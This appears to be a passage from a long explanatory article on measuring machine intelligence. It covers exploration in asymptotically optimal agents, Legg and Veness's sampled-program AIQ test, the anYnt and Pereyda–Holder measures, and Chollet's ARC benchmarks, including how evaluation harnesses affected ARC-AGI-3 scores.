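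Random choices also make the strong standard attainable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq considers expeditions of every length but decides again at each step whether to continue, so a long detour is never certain, and the chance of one lowers Inq's value only slightly. It can gain only a finite amount of information about which environment it is in, so its probability of exploring tends to zero. Inq meets the strong standard in all computable environments if its planning horizon does not keep growing. Cohen and colleagues designed it for environments that keep entering completely new states, such as a chatbot's conversation with a person.

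Optimism is another remedy. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that fits its history, so it ignores the threat and leaves the bay. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, prove that this works for any finite class of environments and for infinite classes that are compact, which roughly means that a finite number of environments can approximate all the others. They also note that Bayesian agents can fail even in a finite class. A Bayesian robot fails with just two environments, one in which leaving is fatal and one in which leaving is rewarded, if it considers the fatal one a hundred times as likely.

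None of these methods can raise an agent's score above AIXI's on the machine AIXI plans with. They may lower it considerably, because asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how much reward an agent loses in its first million steps, and with a discount factor of 0.95 those steps determine practically all of the score. Leike and colleagues describe an example with a safe option that yields a reward of 0.99 and 100 risky options, one of which yields 1 while the rest yield nothing. Over 100 steps, an agent that always takes the safe option loses 1 compared with an agent that knows the best option. Thompson sampling loses about 50, because it tries half the risky options on average before it finds the best one.

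### When exploring is fatal

Exploration can also destroy an agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. They prove that, with probability one, any given event, such as the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become impossible for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent to bring about.

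Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because something it has neglected might lead to a higher reward. Suppose the robot keeps returning to a stairwell, and each attempt to use the stairs has a 1% chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. Such an agent avoids destruction only if it loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can do much can usually also destroy itself.

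The proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more, but the probability that it does so tends to zero over time. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But its guarantee is only as good as the mentor, and someone has to provide that mentor.

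### Counting only environments that allow recovery

A tester could instead leave out environments with irreversible mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if the lasting harm from earlier mistakes tends to zero. More precisely, suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy up to step t, another follows the best, and both act optimally from then on. The difference between their expected values must tend to zero as t grows.

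In recoverable environments, if an agent's expected shortfall tends to zero, its average reward per step approaches the best possible, under mild conditions on the discount function. This result requires recoverability because in the example of the two doors, a robot that picks the wrong door loses 1 at every step forever.

The class of recoverable environments can be narrower than it sounds. Suppose the robot may be in a room ten steps from the nearest reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, the walk back reduces the value it can obtain by 40%, regardless of its age. A building with such a room is therefore not recoverable for the robot, even though the robot can always return. The building becomes recoverable if the robot looks further ahead as it ages, because ten steps are then a shrinking share of its horizon. Inq's guarantee requires a horizon that does not keep growing, so the two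 results are hard to combine.

Restricting the class of environments removes much of the problem with bad priors. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent with an ever-growing horizon is strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic MDPs, where every state remains reachable. But a test limited to such environments would leave out the game with the hidden gun, and over a long run it would give careful and reckless agents nearly the same average reward. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in real ones, because assuming ergodicity rules out catastrophes.

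### Looking for a natural machine

The remaining option is to keep all the environments and find a reference machine without extreme biases. In 2010, Markus Müller considered a process that moves from one universal machine to another, with higher probability when a shorter program can simulate the next machine. He looked for long-run frequencies that could serve as weights, but found that no stable ones exist.

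A simpler test is to require short translators in both directions between a proposed machine and a standard one. For long lifetimes, this excludes the machine behind the indifference prior, because running the standard machine's programs on it takes m extra bits. The test is less effective against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, one translator takes 7 bits, and the length of the other depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the policy and the standard machine. Both translators can be short for a policy as simple as doing nothing. As Leike and Hutter point out, the test also requires someone to choose the standard machine first.

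## Estimating the score by sampling programs

Nobody could calculate universal intelligence exactly, even if everyone agreed on a reference machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimate the score by testing agents on randomly chosen programs, and call the estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient.

### Why sampling makes K unnecessary

As in Solomonoff's method, a program's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The tester can therefore generate programs by tossing coins, run the agent in the environment each program describes, and take a plain average of its rewards. This works like the lottery over three environments described earlier, except that the tester doesn't need to know the odds.

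The resulting weights differ slightly from those in universal intelligence. K depends only on the shortest program for an environment, whereas sampling counts every program that computes it. Legg and Veness accept this difference because sampling saves an enormous amount of computation. An earlier test had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. However, they know only the length of one program for each environment, not the environment's complexity.

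### Turning a program into an environment

Legg and Veness use BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller with eight symbols. A BF program moves along a tape of cells that contain numbers. Its instructions move one cell left or right, raise or lower the number there, read an input, write an output, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that puts a random number in the current cell, so that environments can involve chance.

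At each step, the test gives the program the agent's latest and earlier actions. The first number the program writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the observation. The standard version has five possible actions. The two-symbol program ",." reads the latest action and writes it out, so the five actions earn −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100, and an agent can learn this environment by trying each action once.

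Because some programs never finish, Legg and Veness discard any program that needs more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action. About 90% of programs stay within this limit, partly because the test ends a program's turn once it tries to write more than a reward and an observation. Raising the limit had no measurable effect on the scores. Legg and Veness also discard programs that lack a read or a write instruction, and they delete code that cancels itself, such as "+-".

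Legg and Veness also changed how the test counts rewards. Universal intelligence limits the total reward, but nobody can tell whether a random program obeys that limit, so they average the rewards over a fixed number of steps. Discounting would also solve the problem, but it would give the least weight to later steps, when the agent has learned the most. A random bit at the start of each program determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of zero.

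### Reducing sampling error

An agent's score depends partly on which programs are sampled. If its results on individual programs have a standard deviation of 60 points, a sample of 10,000 programs gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. Halving that margin would take 40,000 programs.

Legg and Veness reduce the error in three ways. They compare agents on the same programs, so an easy sample helps both. They run each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so some of the luck cancels out. Finally, they group programs by features such as length, test more programs from the groups where results vary most, and weight each group by its true probability. The grouping improved efficiency about fourfold. For one agent, it reduced the share of tested programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%.

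### Six agents in the expected order

Legg and Veness tested six agents, listed here from the simplest to the most sophisticated:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores all observations.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, with a table of action values for each observation.
- Q(λ) also gives earlier actions some credit for a reward.
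- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

They used 10,000 programs per test, except for MC-AIXI, which requires much more computation. After 100,000 steps per program, the scores followed the order of the list. With shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower. MC-AIXI lost its lead because its model takes longer to learn, but the other agents kept the same order.

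Random scored zero, as intended. In Legg and Veness's graph, the other agents all scored between 35 and 60. Freq therefore scored at least 58% as high as MC-AIXI, although it ignores its observations. Most of the score apparently comes from finding an action with a high average reward.

Legg and Veness consider the results a sign that a simple, natural reference machine gives sensible rankings. BF was the first machine they tried, so they did not pick it for its results. But they acknowledge that this is only one data point. The expected order also reflects what researchers already believed about these agents, so matching it is weak evidence that the test would rank unfamiliar agents correctly.

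### Replications and the effect of settings

Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiment with a new sample of programs. The table gives his scores minus the original ones, with confidence intervals.

| Agent | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
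| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The order of the agents' best scores stayed the same. MC-AIXI's larger differences may come from its settings, which Legg and Veness did not report. Vadinský tried 840 combinations of settings, which averaged 47.5 points over 100,000 steps. Versions that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned two to five steps ahead averaged 49.5. The worst group of settings he identified averaged 26.8, and the best averaged 51.9. This 25-point gap is as wide as the whole range of Legg and Veness's graph, so a poorly tuned MC-AIXI can rank below much simpler agents.

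The two studies disagree about how the number of possible actions affects the results. Legg and Veness found qualitatively similar results with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols, although learning took longer with more symbols. In Vadinský's replication, the ranking of the agents changed as the number of actions grew, and every agent except Freq scored lower. He suggests that he may have tuned the agents too closely to the five-symbol version.

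In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. He suspects the test may not be complex enough, because the differences between agents are small. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), he still considers it the most suitable practical candidate among the methods he reviewed.

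A later experiment supports his suspicion about complexity. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared Q-learning with two neural network agents, VPG and PPO. With enough training, all three reached similar maximum scores, so the test distinguished them mainly by how quickly they learned. The neural networks did worse than Q-learning at first, and PPO learned faster than VPG.

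### What the sampled environments contain

Short programs are common in the sample, and many of them give an agent little to learn. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 valid programs, and almost 40% had at most ten symbols. They thought programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, but many with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

Vadinský lists several kinds of simple environment. In some, chance alone determines the rewards. In others, the agent receives no observation, or a random number replaces its action before the program uses it. His list doesn't show how common each kind is. When rewards don't depend on the agent's actions, all agents do equally well on average, and the environment adds zero to their average score because the test also runs it with the rewards reversed. If 40% of the sampled programs were of this kind, no agent could score above 60.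 Without a count of these programs, nobody can tell whether a score of 55 is close to the maximum or far below it.

The sample also contains different programs that compute the same environment. For example, "+,." does the same as ",." because the read instruction overwrites the number that "+" changed. Removing pairs such as "+-" does not remove these duplicates. There are eleven ways to add one symbol to ",." without changing the environment. If BF's symbols, the random instruction and the end marker are all equally likely, each of the eleven longer programs is a tenth as likely as the original, but together they are slightly more likely. This repetition doesn't bias the estimate, because sampling is meant to give more weight to an environment that many programs compute. But it uses up tests on environments the agent has already faced.

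Episode length limits which patterns an agent can learn. With five observations and five actions, a Q-learning table has 25 entries, so 1,000 steps give each entry an average of 40 trials. With 20 observations and 20 actions, the table has 400 entries, and each gets an average of 2.5 trials. Freq needs only 20 entries in that case, so each gets an average of 50 trials, which may be another reason why larger action spaces did not lower its score. Vadinský found no significant overall effect when he gave agents more detailed observations, possibly because many of the programs put little useful information in them.

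A longer memory can also require more experience than an episode provides, as in Hutter's coin-flip example. Averaged over all of Vadinský's settings, MC-AIXI scored 35.1 with 1,000 steps and 47.5 with 100,000. Legg and Veness found no clear gain from extending its memory of recent history beyond a certain depth, but they tested this only with 50,000 steps and suggest that longer episodes might change the result.

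### The anYnt tests for people and machines

Researchers in Spain and Australia led the anYnt project. They wanted a test that any person, animal or machine could take through a suitable interface, and that would give a more reliable result the longer it ran. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that sampling environments by simplicity weight suits such a test poorly, because an environment with a complexity of 1 bit would come up half the time. If the tester ruled out repeats, the sample would be little more than a list of environments from simplest to most complex.

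They also question how simplicity weights rank agents. Suppose one agent solves every environment with a complexity below 20 bits and none above, while another does reasonably well in all of them. They doubt that the first is more intelligent. Choosing programs with high K would not guarantee difficult environments, because an agent may never encounter the complicated part of a program.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues therefore restrict the environments in two ways:

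1. The agent must always be able to influence its rewards. This excludes environments with constant or purely random rewards. It also excludes the two-door example in which one choice fixes every later reward. An agent may still get stuck in a worse part of an environment, as long as its actions there continue to matter.
2. Rewards must range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random should average zero. This excludes environments that are generous or hostile to everyone. The score is the average reward per step, so an agent can't raise it just by collecting small positive rewards for longer.

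Checking random programs for these properties would take too much computation or be impossible, so the project built a class of environments guaranteed to have them. Legg and Veness describe the versions used to compare people and machines as small Markov decision processes with three, six or nine states. The transitions between states are random, and the rewards and punishments move between states along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing its description with gzip. Legg and Veness object that such environments are far from the full range that universal intelligence covers.

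In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave the tests to people and to a Q-learning agent to check whether the tests worked. One criterion was that the difference in scores should match the expected difference in intelligence. But according to Legg and Veness, people did no better than simple Q-learning with a table. Unless we expect this algorithm to be as intelligent as a person, the result counts against the tests by that criterion.

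Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. For example, an agent with three actions in each of nine states has to keep track of 27 values, which is easy for a program but hard for a person. Even if the test includes only environments where actions matter, those environments may not reward the kinds of learning people are good at.

### Counting similar tests only once

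The tests described so far use artificial environments, but Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, start from existing tests, which they call domains. Their AIQ is a different measure from Legg and Veness's AIQ. They object that random programs rarely produce complex environments, and that a result on one such program shows little about which abilities an agent lacks. They also criticise collections of existing tests that weight every test equally, because a designer can raise the average by concentrating on a few well-chosen tests.

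Pereyda and Holder measure how complex a domain is by training neural networks of many random sizes on it. They divide the range of possible performance into 30 intervals, find the smallest network that reaches each one, and combine these sizes into a single number. A domain is more complex if it takes larger networks to do well on it.

They measure how different two domains are by training a network on mixtures of both. Suppose it gets 90% right on each domain separately. If it also gets 90% on every mixture, the difference is zero. If its accuracy falls steadily to 70% at an equal mixture and then rises steadily back to 90%, the difference is the area of the dip, ½ × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1.

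These measurements place each domain at a point in space. A domain's distance from the origin represents its complexity, and its direction depends on how much it differs from the other domains. An agent's performance, between 0 and 1, moves each point towards the origin. The agent's score is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the origin and all the resulting points.

Suppose two unrelated domains lie at (4, 0) and (0, 3). An agent that does perfectly on both scores 6, the area of the triangle these points form with the origin. Adding a simpler version of the first domain at (2, 0) doesn't change the score because the point lies on the triangle's edge. Adding a near-duplicate at (3.9, 0.2) raises it only to 6.25. With a plain average over ten copies of the first domain and one of the second, an agent that does perfectly on the first and fails the second would score 91%.

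Under the volume score, however, that agent gets zero because its points all lie on one line. An agent that fails both domains also gets zero. The correction for duplicates therefore makes the score very sensitive to failure on any domain unlike the rest.

Pereyda and Holder demonstrate their method on four sets of images and two tasks of balancing a pole on a cart. They chose these because researchers already have a good idea of how similar and complex they are. Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that most are trivial for modern systems, and leave larger and more varied tasks to future work.

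Pereyda and Holder also acknowledge that the measured differences depend on which networks they train. Two domains may come out as similar with one network and different with another that processes images differently. Goodman's objection to similarity applies here too, since the networks determine which resemblances count. In Legg and Veness's test, the programming language similarly influences which environments are common. But their test gives an environment more weight if it can be written in many ways, whereas Pereyda and Holder try to count similar domains only once.

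## The ARC tests, in which every task is new

An agent may do well on a test because it learns quickly or because its designers prepared it for the tasks. The scores described so far do not separate these explanations. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) bases its definition of intelligence on the difference between them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, also designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which every task has its own rule. The newest version consists of video games that come without instructions.

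### Why skill alone is not enough

Chollet argues that developers can give a system any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably learn many other things. We can't infer that a chess program could learn other things, because its programmers may have supplied its skill. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the process that produced the program.

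Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires new skills. Suppose two parcel robots learn to deliver equally well in a new building after the same amount of practice, but one had a floor plan from the start. He would call the robot without the plan more intelligent, because it achieved the same skill with less information.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet divides a learner into an intelligent system and a skill program. During training, the system receives situations from a task, gets feedback and keeps rewriting the skill program. The final program is then tested on new situations without the system's help. For the parcel robot, the system is the robot's learning algorithm and the skill program is the delivery routine that the algorithm produces.

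The formula uses three quantities, each a fraction of the Kolmogorov complexity of the solution. The solution is the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill on the new situations.

- Priors (P) are the fraction of the solution that the system already has when it starts.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that is new to the system at each training step, added up over all the steps.
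- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the fraction of the solution that is still missing after combining what the system had at the start with the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

Writing K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y, the last quantity is

GD = K(solution | training solution, initial system) / K(solution).

The intelligence of a system is then the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

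ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E).

Here θ is the required skill and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that leads to this skill, and p(C) is the probability of C. A system that reaches the required skill half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

Suppose the solution takes 100 bits and the training situations contain 40 of them. Robot A starts with 10 other relevant bits, and robot B, which has the floor plan, starts with 50. A is still missing 50 bits, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. B is missing only 10, so its ratio is 0.1/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.11. If both robots reach the required skill, A gets nine times as much credit as B. If A had to see all the training information twice before absorbing it, its experience would count double and its ratio would fall to 0.5/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.56.

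A task adds nothing to the score if its generalisation difficulty is zero, for example when the shortest program that works in training also works afterwards. Chollet gives a contrasting example with labelled points on a line, where −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". A very short program that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". But the next point, −0.1, is "true", so this program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

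Chollet concludes that intelligence can't consist of finding the simplest program that fits the data. This seems to contradict Solomonoff's method, but that method can also fall back on longer programs after a surprise. If −0.1 had been "false" in the example, the short program would have been right and the nearest neighbour wrong.

### How this differs from universal intelligence

Chollet counts only tasks within a chosen scope, whereas universal intelligence covers a whole class of computable environments. For a test of human-like intelligence, he would set the value ω to zero for any task irrelevant to people. He cites the no-free-lunch result, which implies that a learner must make assumptions about its data. People's built-in assumptions make them efficient at certain tasks, which Chollet considers the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He rejects Legg and Hutter's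 attempt to put all intelligence on a single absolute scale.

The two measures also treat built-in knowledge differently. Legg and Hutter would accept an agent that looks up every answer in an enormous table. Chollet's formula would score that agent close to zero, because it has most of the solution before it starts and has nothing left to generalise.

Chollet's formula still depends on which tasks the tester values, so two testers can rank the same systems differently. Like universal intelligence, the formula also depends on a reference machine and can't be computed. As a practical substitute, Chollet recommends that testers compare systems with similar prior knowledge, state what knowledge the test assumes, limit practice, and use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

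### A puzzle with a new rule

Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, and one or more test inputs. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to each test input. A grid can have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The test-taker has to choose the size of the answer grid and fill in every cell, and gets no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

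Here is an invented puzzle in the same format, with red, green and blue cells on an empty background. Each input is above its output.

```
Example 1     Example 2     Example 3     Test

R R . .       B . G G       . R . R       G . . B B
R . . B       . . G G       . . . .       . . . . B
. . . .       . . . .       B B . .       G . G . .
. G . .       . . . .       . . . R       . . . . G

R R R         G G           B B B B       ?
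```

The first example fits a rule that the output copies the colour of the top left cell, or that it has as many cells as the largest object. The second rules out both, because the output doesn't match the blue top left cell, and it has two cells while the largest object has four. The third shows that the output doesn't have one cell per colour, since there are only two colours, and that it doesn't use the most common colour, which is red. One rule that fits all three examples is that the output has one cell for each object, in the colour of the largest object. The test input has five objects and the largest is blue, so the answer is a row of five blue cells, although no example had five objects or an output of that length.

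This reasoning requires the solver to know how to see touching cells of one colour as an object, count the objects and compare their sizes. Chollet lets tasks require only this kind of knowledge, which he takes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. ARC's rules can involve objects that persist behind others or stop on contact, quantities up to about ten, and geometrical ideas such as symmetry, rotation and being inside something. They don't involve language or learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

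The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, 200 of which Chollet kept private. He and others made most of the tasks by hand. If a single program had generated them all, a developer could have worked out how it worked and solved every task without any general ability.

### From 20% to 95% on grid puzzles

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. The winning entry in a 2020 competition scored 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best scores were still around 34% in early 2024, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold. The top score reached 55.5% in that year's competition. Test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights while working on the test, was an important advance. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, then made further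 progress.

In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet had founded with Mike Knoop, released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. The new puzzles often combine several rules, and people take about five minutes to do each one, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier ones. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. Language models without extended reasoning scored 0%, and reasoning systems scored in the single digits.

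OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. A team from Nvidia won that year's competition with 24%, using a small model and many artificial puzzles. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra model. The competition score is not directly comparable with the others, because competition entries run under strict computing limits.

### Training on the family instead of the items

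Every item on a test can be new and still be of a familiar kind. Suppose a developer writes 30 ways to pick out an object, 30 ways to change it and 30 ways to arrange the result, which combine into 27,000 rules. A model that trains on thousands of these rules may never see the one in the puzzle above, but it will have practised counting objects and finding the largest one many times.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, describes how to do this on a large scale. A model invents new puzzles, solves them and checks the solutions automatically. It then trains on the reasoning that worked, and the cycle can produce millions of tasks. The method works best if the public and private tasks are alike. ARC-AGI-2's designers made its three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each similar so that scores would be comparable. eWeek describes the tasks in these sets as independent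 and identically distributed.

The foundation believes that leading models have trained on such puzzles, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still used ARC's colours, green for 3 and magenta for 6. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles. But because those puzzles are widely available online, it doesn't show how much the model practised on similar ones.

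In Chollet's formula, this practice raises a system's priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty, so it should reduce the credit for each solved task. A percentage of tasks solved does not correct for this, so a system that trained on a million similar puzzles gets the same score as one that had never seen a grid if both solve the same number.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover them by acting. The game changes only when the agent acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

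Suppose pressing a key moves a small square, and touching a cross rotates a shape elsewhere on the screen. A player might notice that the rotated shape resembles one on a closed gate, and guess that the gate opens when the two match. The next level might also limit the number of moves. In ARC-AGI-3, the first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoid letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go".

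They also compare the games with each other. Two games are too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the combined length of two separate solutions. This is a weak requirement. If two 1,000-line solutions share 500 lines, a program that combines them has 1,500 lines, which is only 25% shorter than 2,000, so the games count as different. When the separate solutions are equally long, the test excludes a pair only if solving the second game takes almost no extra code.

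There are three sets of games. The 25 public games are for demonstration and are easier. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and are used in competitions. The private games have many mechanics that don't appear in the public ones, to make training on games of this kind less useful.

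### How the efficiency score works

The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing the game for the first time. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, with ten people attempting each game. It takes roughly the median number of actions among those who completed a level as the human baseline, h. An agent that needs a actions gets

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

for that level, and zero if it doesn't complete it. *ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula with the square outside the limit, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum. *Schema* (2026), which describes a system that plays these games, uses the version above.

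Later levels count more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. Suppose people need 10 actions for each of five levels. An agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions, then gets stuck. Its levels score 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. The weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1875 = 1.6875, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 11.25%. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6/15 = 40% here. The final score is the average over all games.

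The number of actions an agent takes measures part of what Chollet calls experience, because actions determine how much of the game the agent has seen. The score doesn't count thinking time, so an agent can consider a move for an hour without losing points. It also doesn't account for what the agent learned before the test, though ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to limit the advantage of such knowledge.

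When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who attempted each game completed it, not that an average person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48%.

### Results on ARC-AGI-3

A language model needs a harness to play these games. This software sends the model the screen, passes the model's actions to the game and determines which parts of its own history the model can access. ARC Prize's Standard harness is minimal and works the same way for every company's models. The table gives the set of games and the harness for each result.

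| Date (2026) | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
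| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

On the semi-private games with the Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the models had used different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in earlier coverage.

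According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra running with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. It now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

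Smaller systems do much worse. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on hidden competition games for a system that ran offline on one graphics processor for nine hours. It also lists scores of up to 100% on public games for systems that used leading commercial models with no time limit.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI found two reasons for GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. After each action, the Standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again before every move. It could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64 by 64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about the last 42 screens.

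OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary (compaction). This nearly tripled the score on the public games and cut the model's output text to a sixth. The Provider Adapter makes the same two changes. The harness is in effect part of the agent's state map, because it helps determine which parts of the history are available for the next decision. The Standard harness keeps recent screens and the model's notes, much like a map that keeps only the last few observations.

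This made a large difference to Astra's scores. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with extended reasoning switched off. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at the lowest reasoning setting and 62.7% at the highest. Perhaps it did better with reasoning off than at the lowest setting because it wrote more of its thinking into its visible replies, and the harness kept those.

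Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' criticism that Astra's top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. This objection is partly fair when comparing companies. But the adapter lets the model remember its own reasoning and gives it no hints about the games. People also remember their plans from one move to the next, so in this respect the adapter brings the test closer to the conditions under which people played. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its own harness, compared with the official 30.16%. The claim probably concerns the public games, since the others are not generally available.

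Other harnesses do contain help with particular games. The foundation released one that scores 100% on all public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing only three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. One of them raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. For this reason, the official leaderboard never includes results on public games. An entrant in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that tests on public games did not reliably predict the score on hidden ones.

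### What a high score shows

The semi-private results are much harder to explain by memorised solutions. Unless the games leaked, Astra had to discover their rules during play. Its notes support this, as it used them to record the positions of objects and the effects of each control in a compact code of its own, and to list its planned moves in order. When ARC Prize also gave it tools for writing programs, it wrote a separate program to solve a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and checked its predictions against what happened.

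It is less clear how much earlier practice on similar games helped Astra. Anyone can study the 25 public games and generate thousands of others in the same format. The foundation says its leaderboard is for models without special preparation, "to the extent possible", but outsiders can't inspect a company's training data. Two models with the same score could therefore have very different intelligence by Chollet's definition. The score also leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

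At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day say artificial general intelligence was created around then, perhaps with Astra. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals and involve no chance, so they leave out much of what people learn to handle. ARC Prize said before the results came in that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It regards each version of the test as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, and plans new versions as that gap changes.

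Critics have long accused AI sceptics of redefining intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something. Chollet answered this in 2019 by arguing that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. ARC was his attempt at such a task, so his reply is weaker when a system solves nearly all of it. In the same paper, he suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and said it could fail if ARC had shortcuts. He also acknowledged that nobody had tested whether ARC scores predict success at anything else. Now that systems solve most of the tasks, researchers can test this directly by comparing the systems' scores with how well they learn unfamiliar real work.

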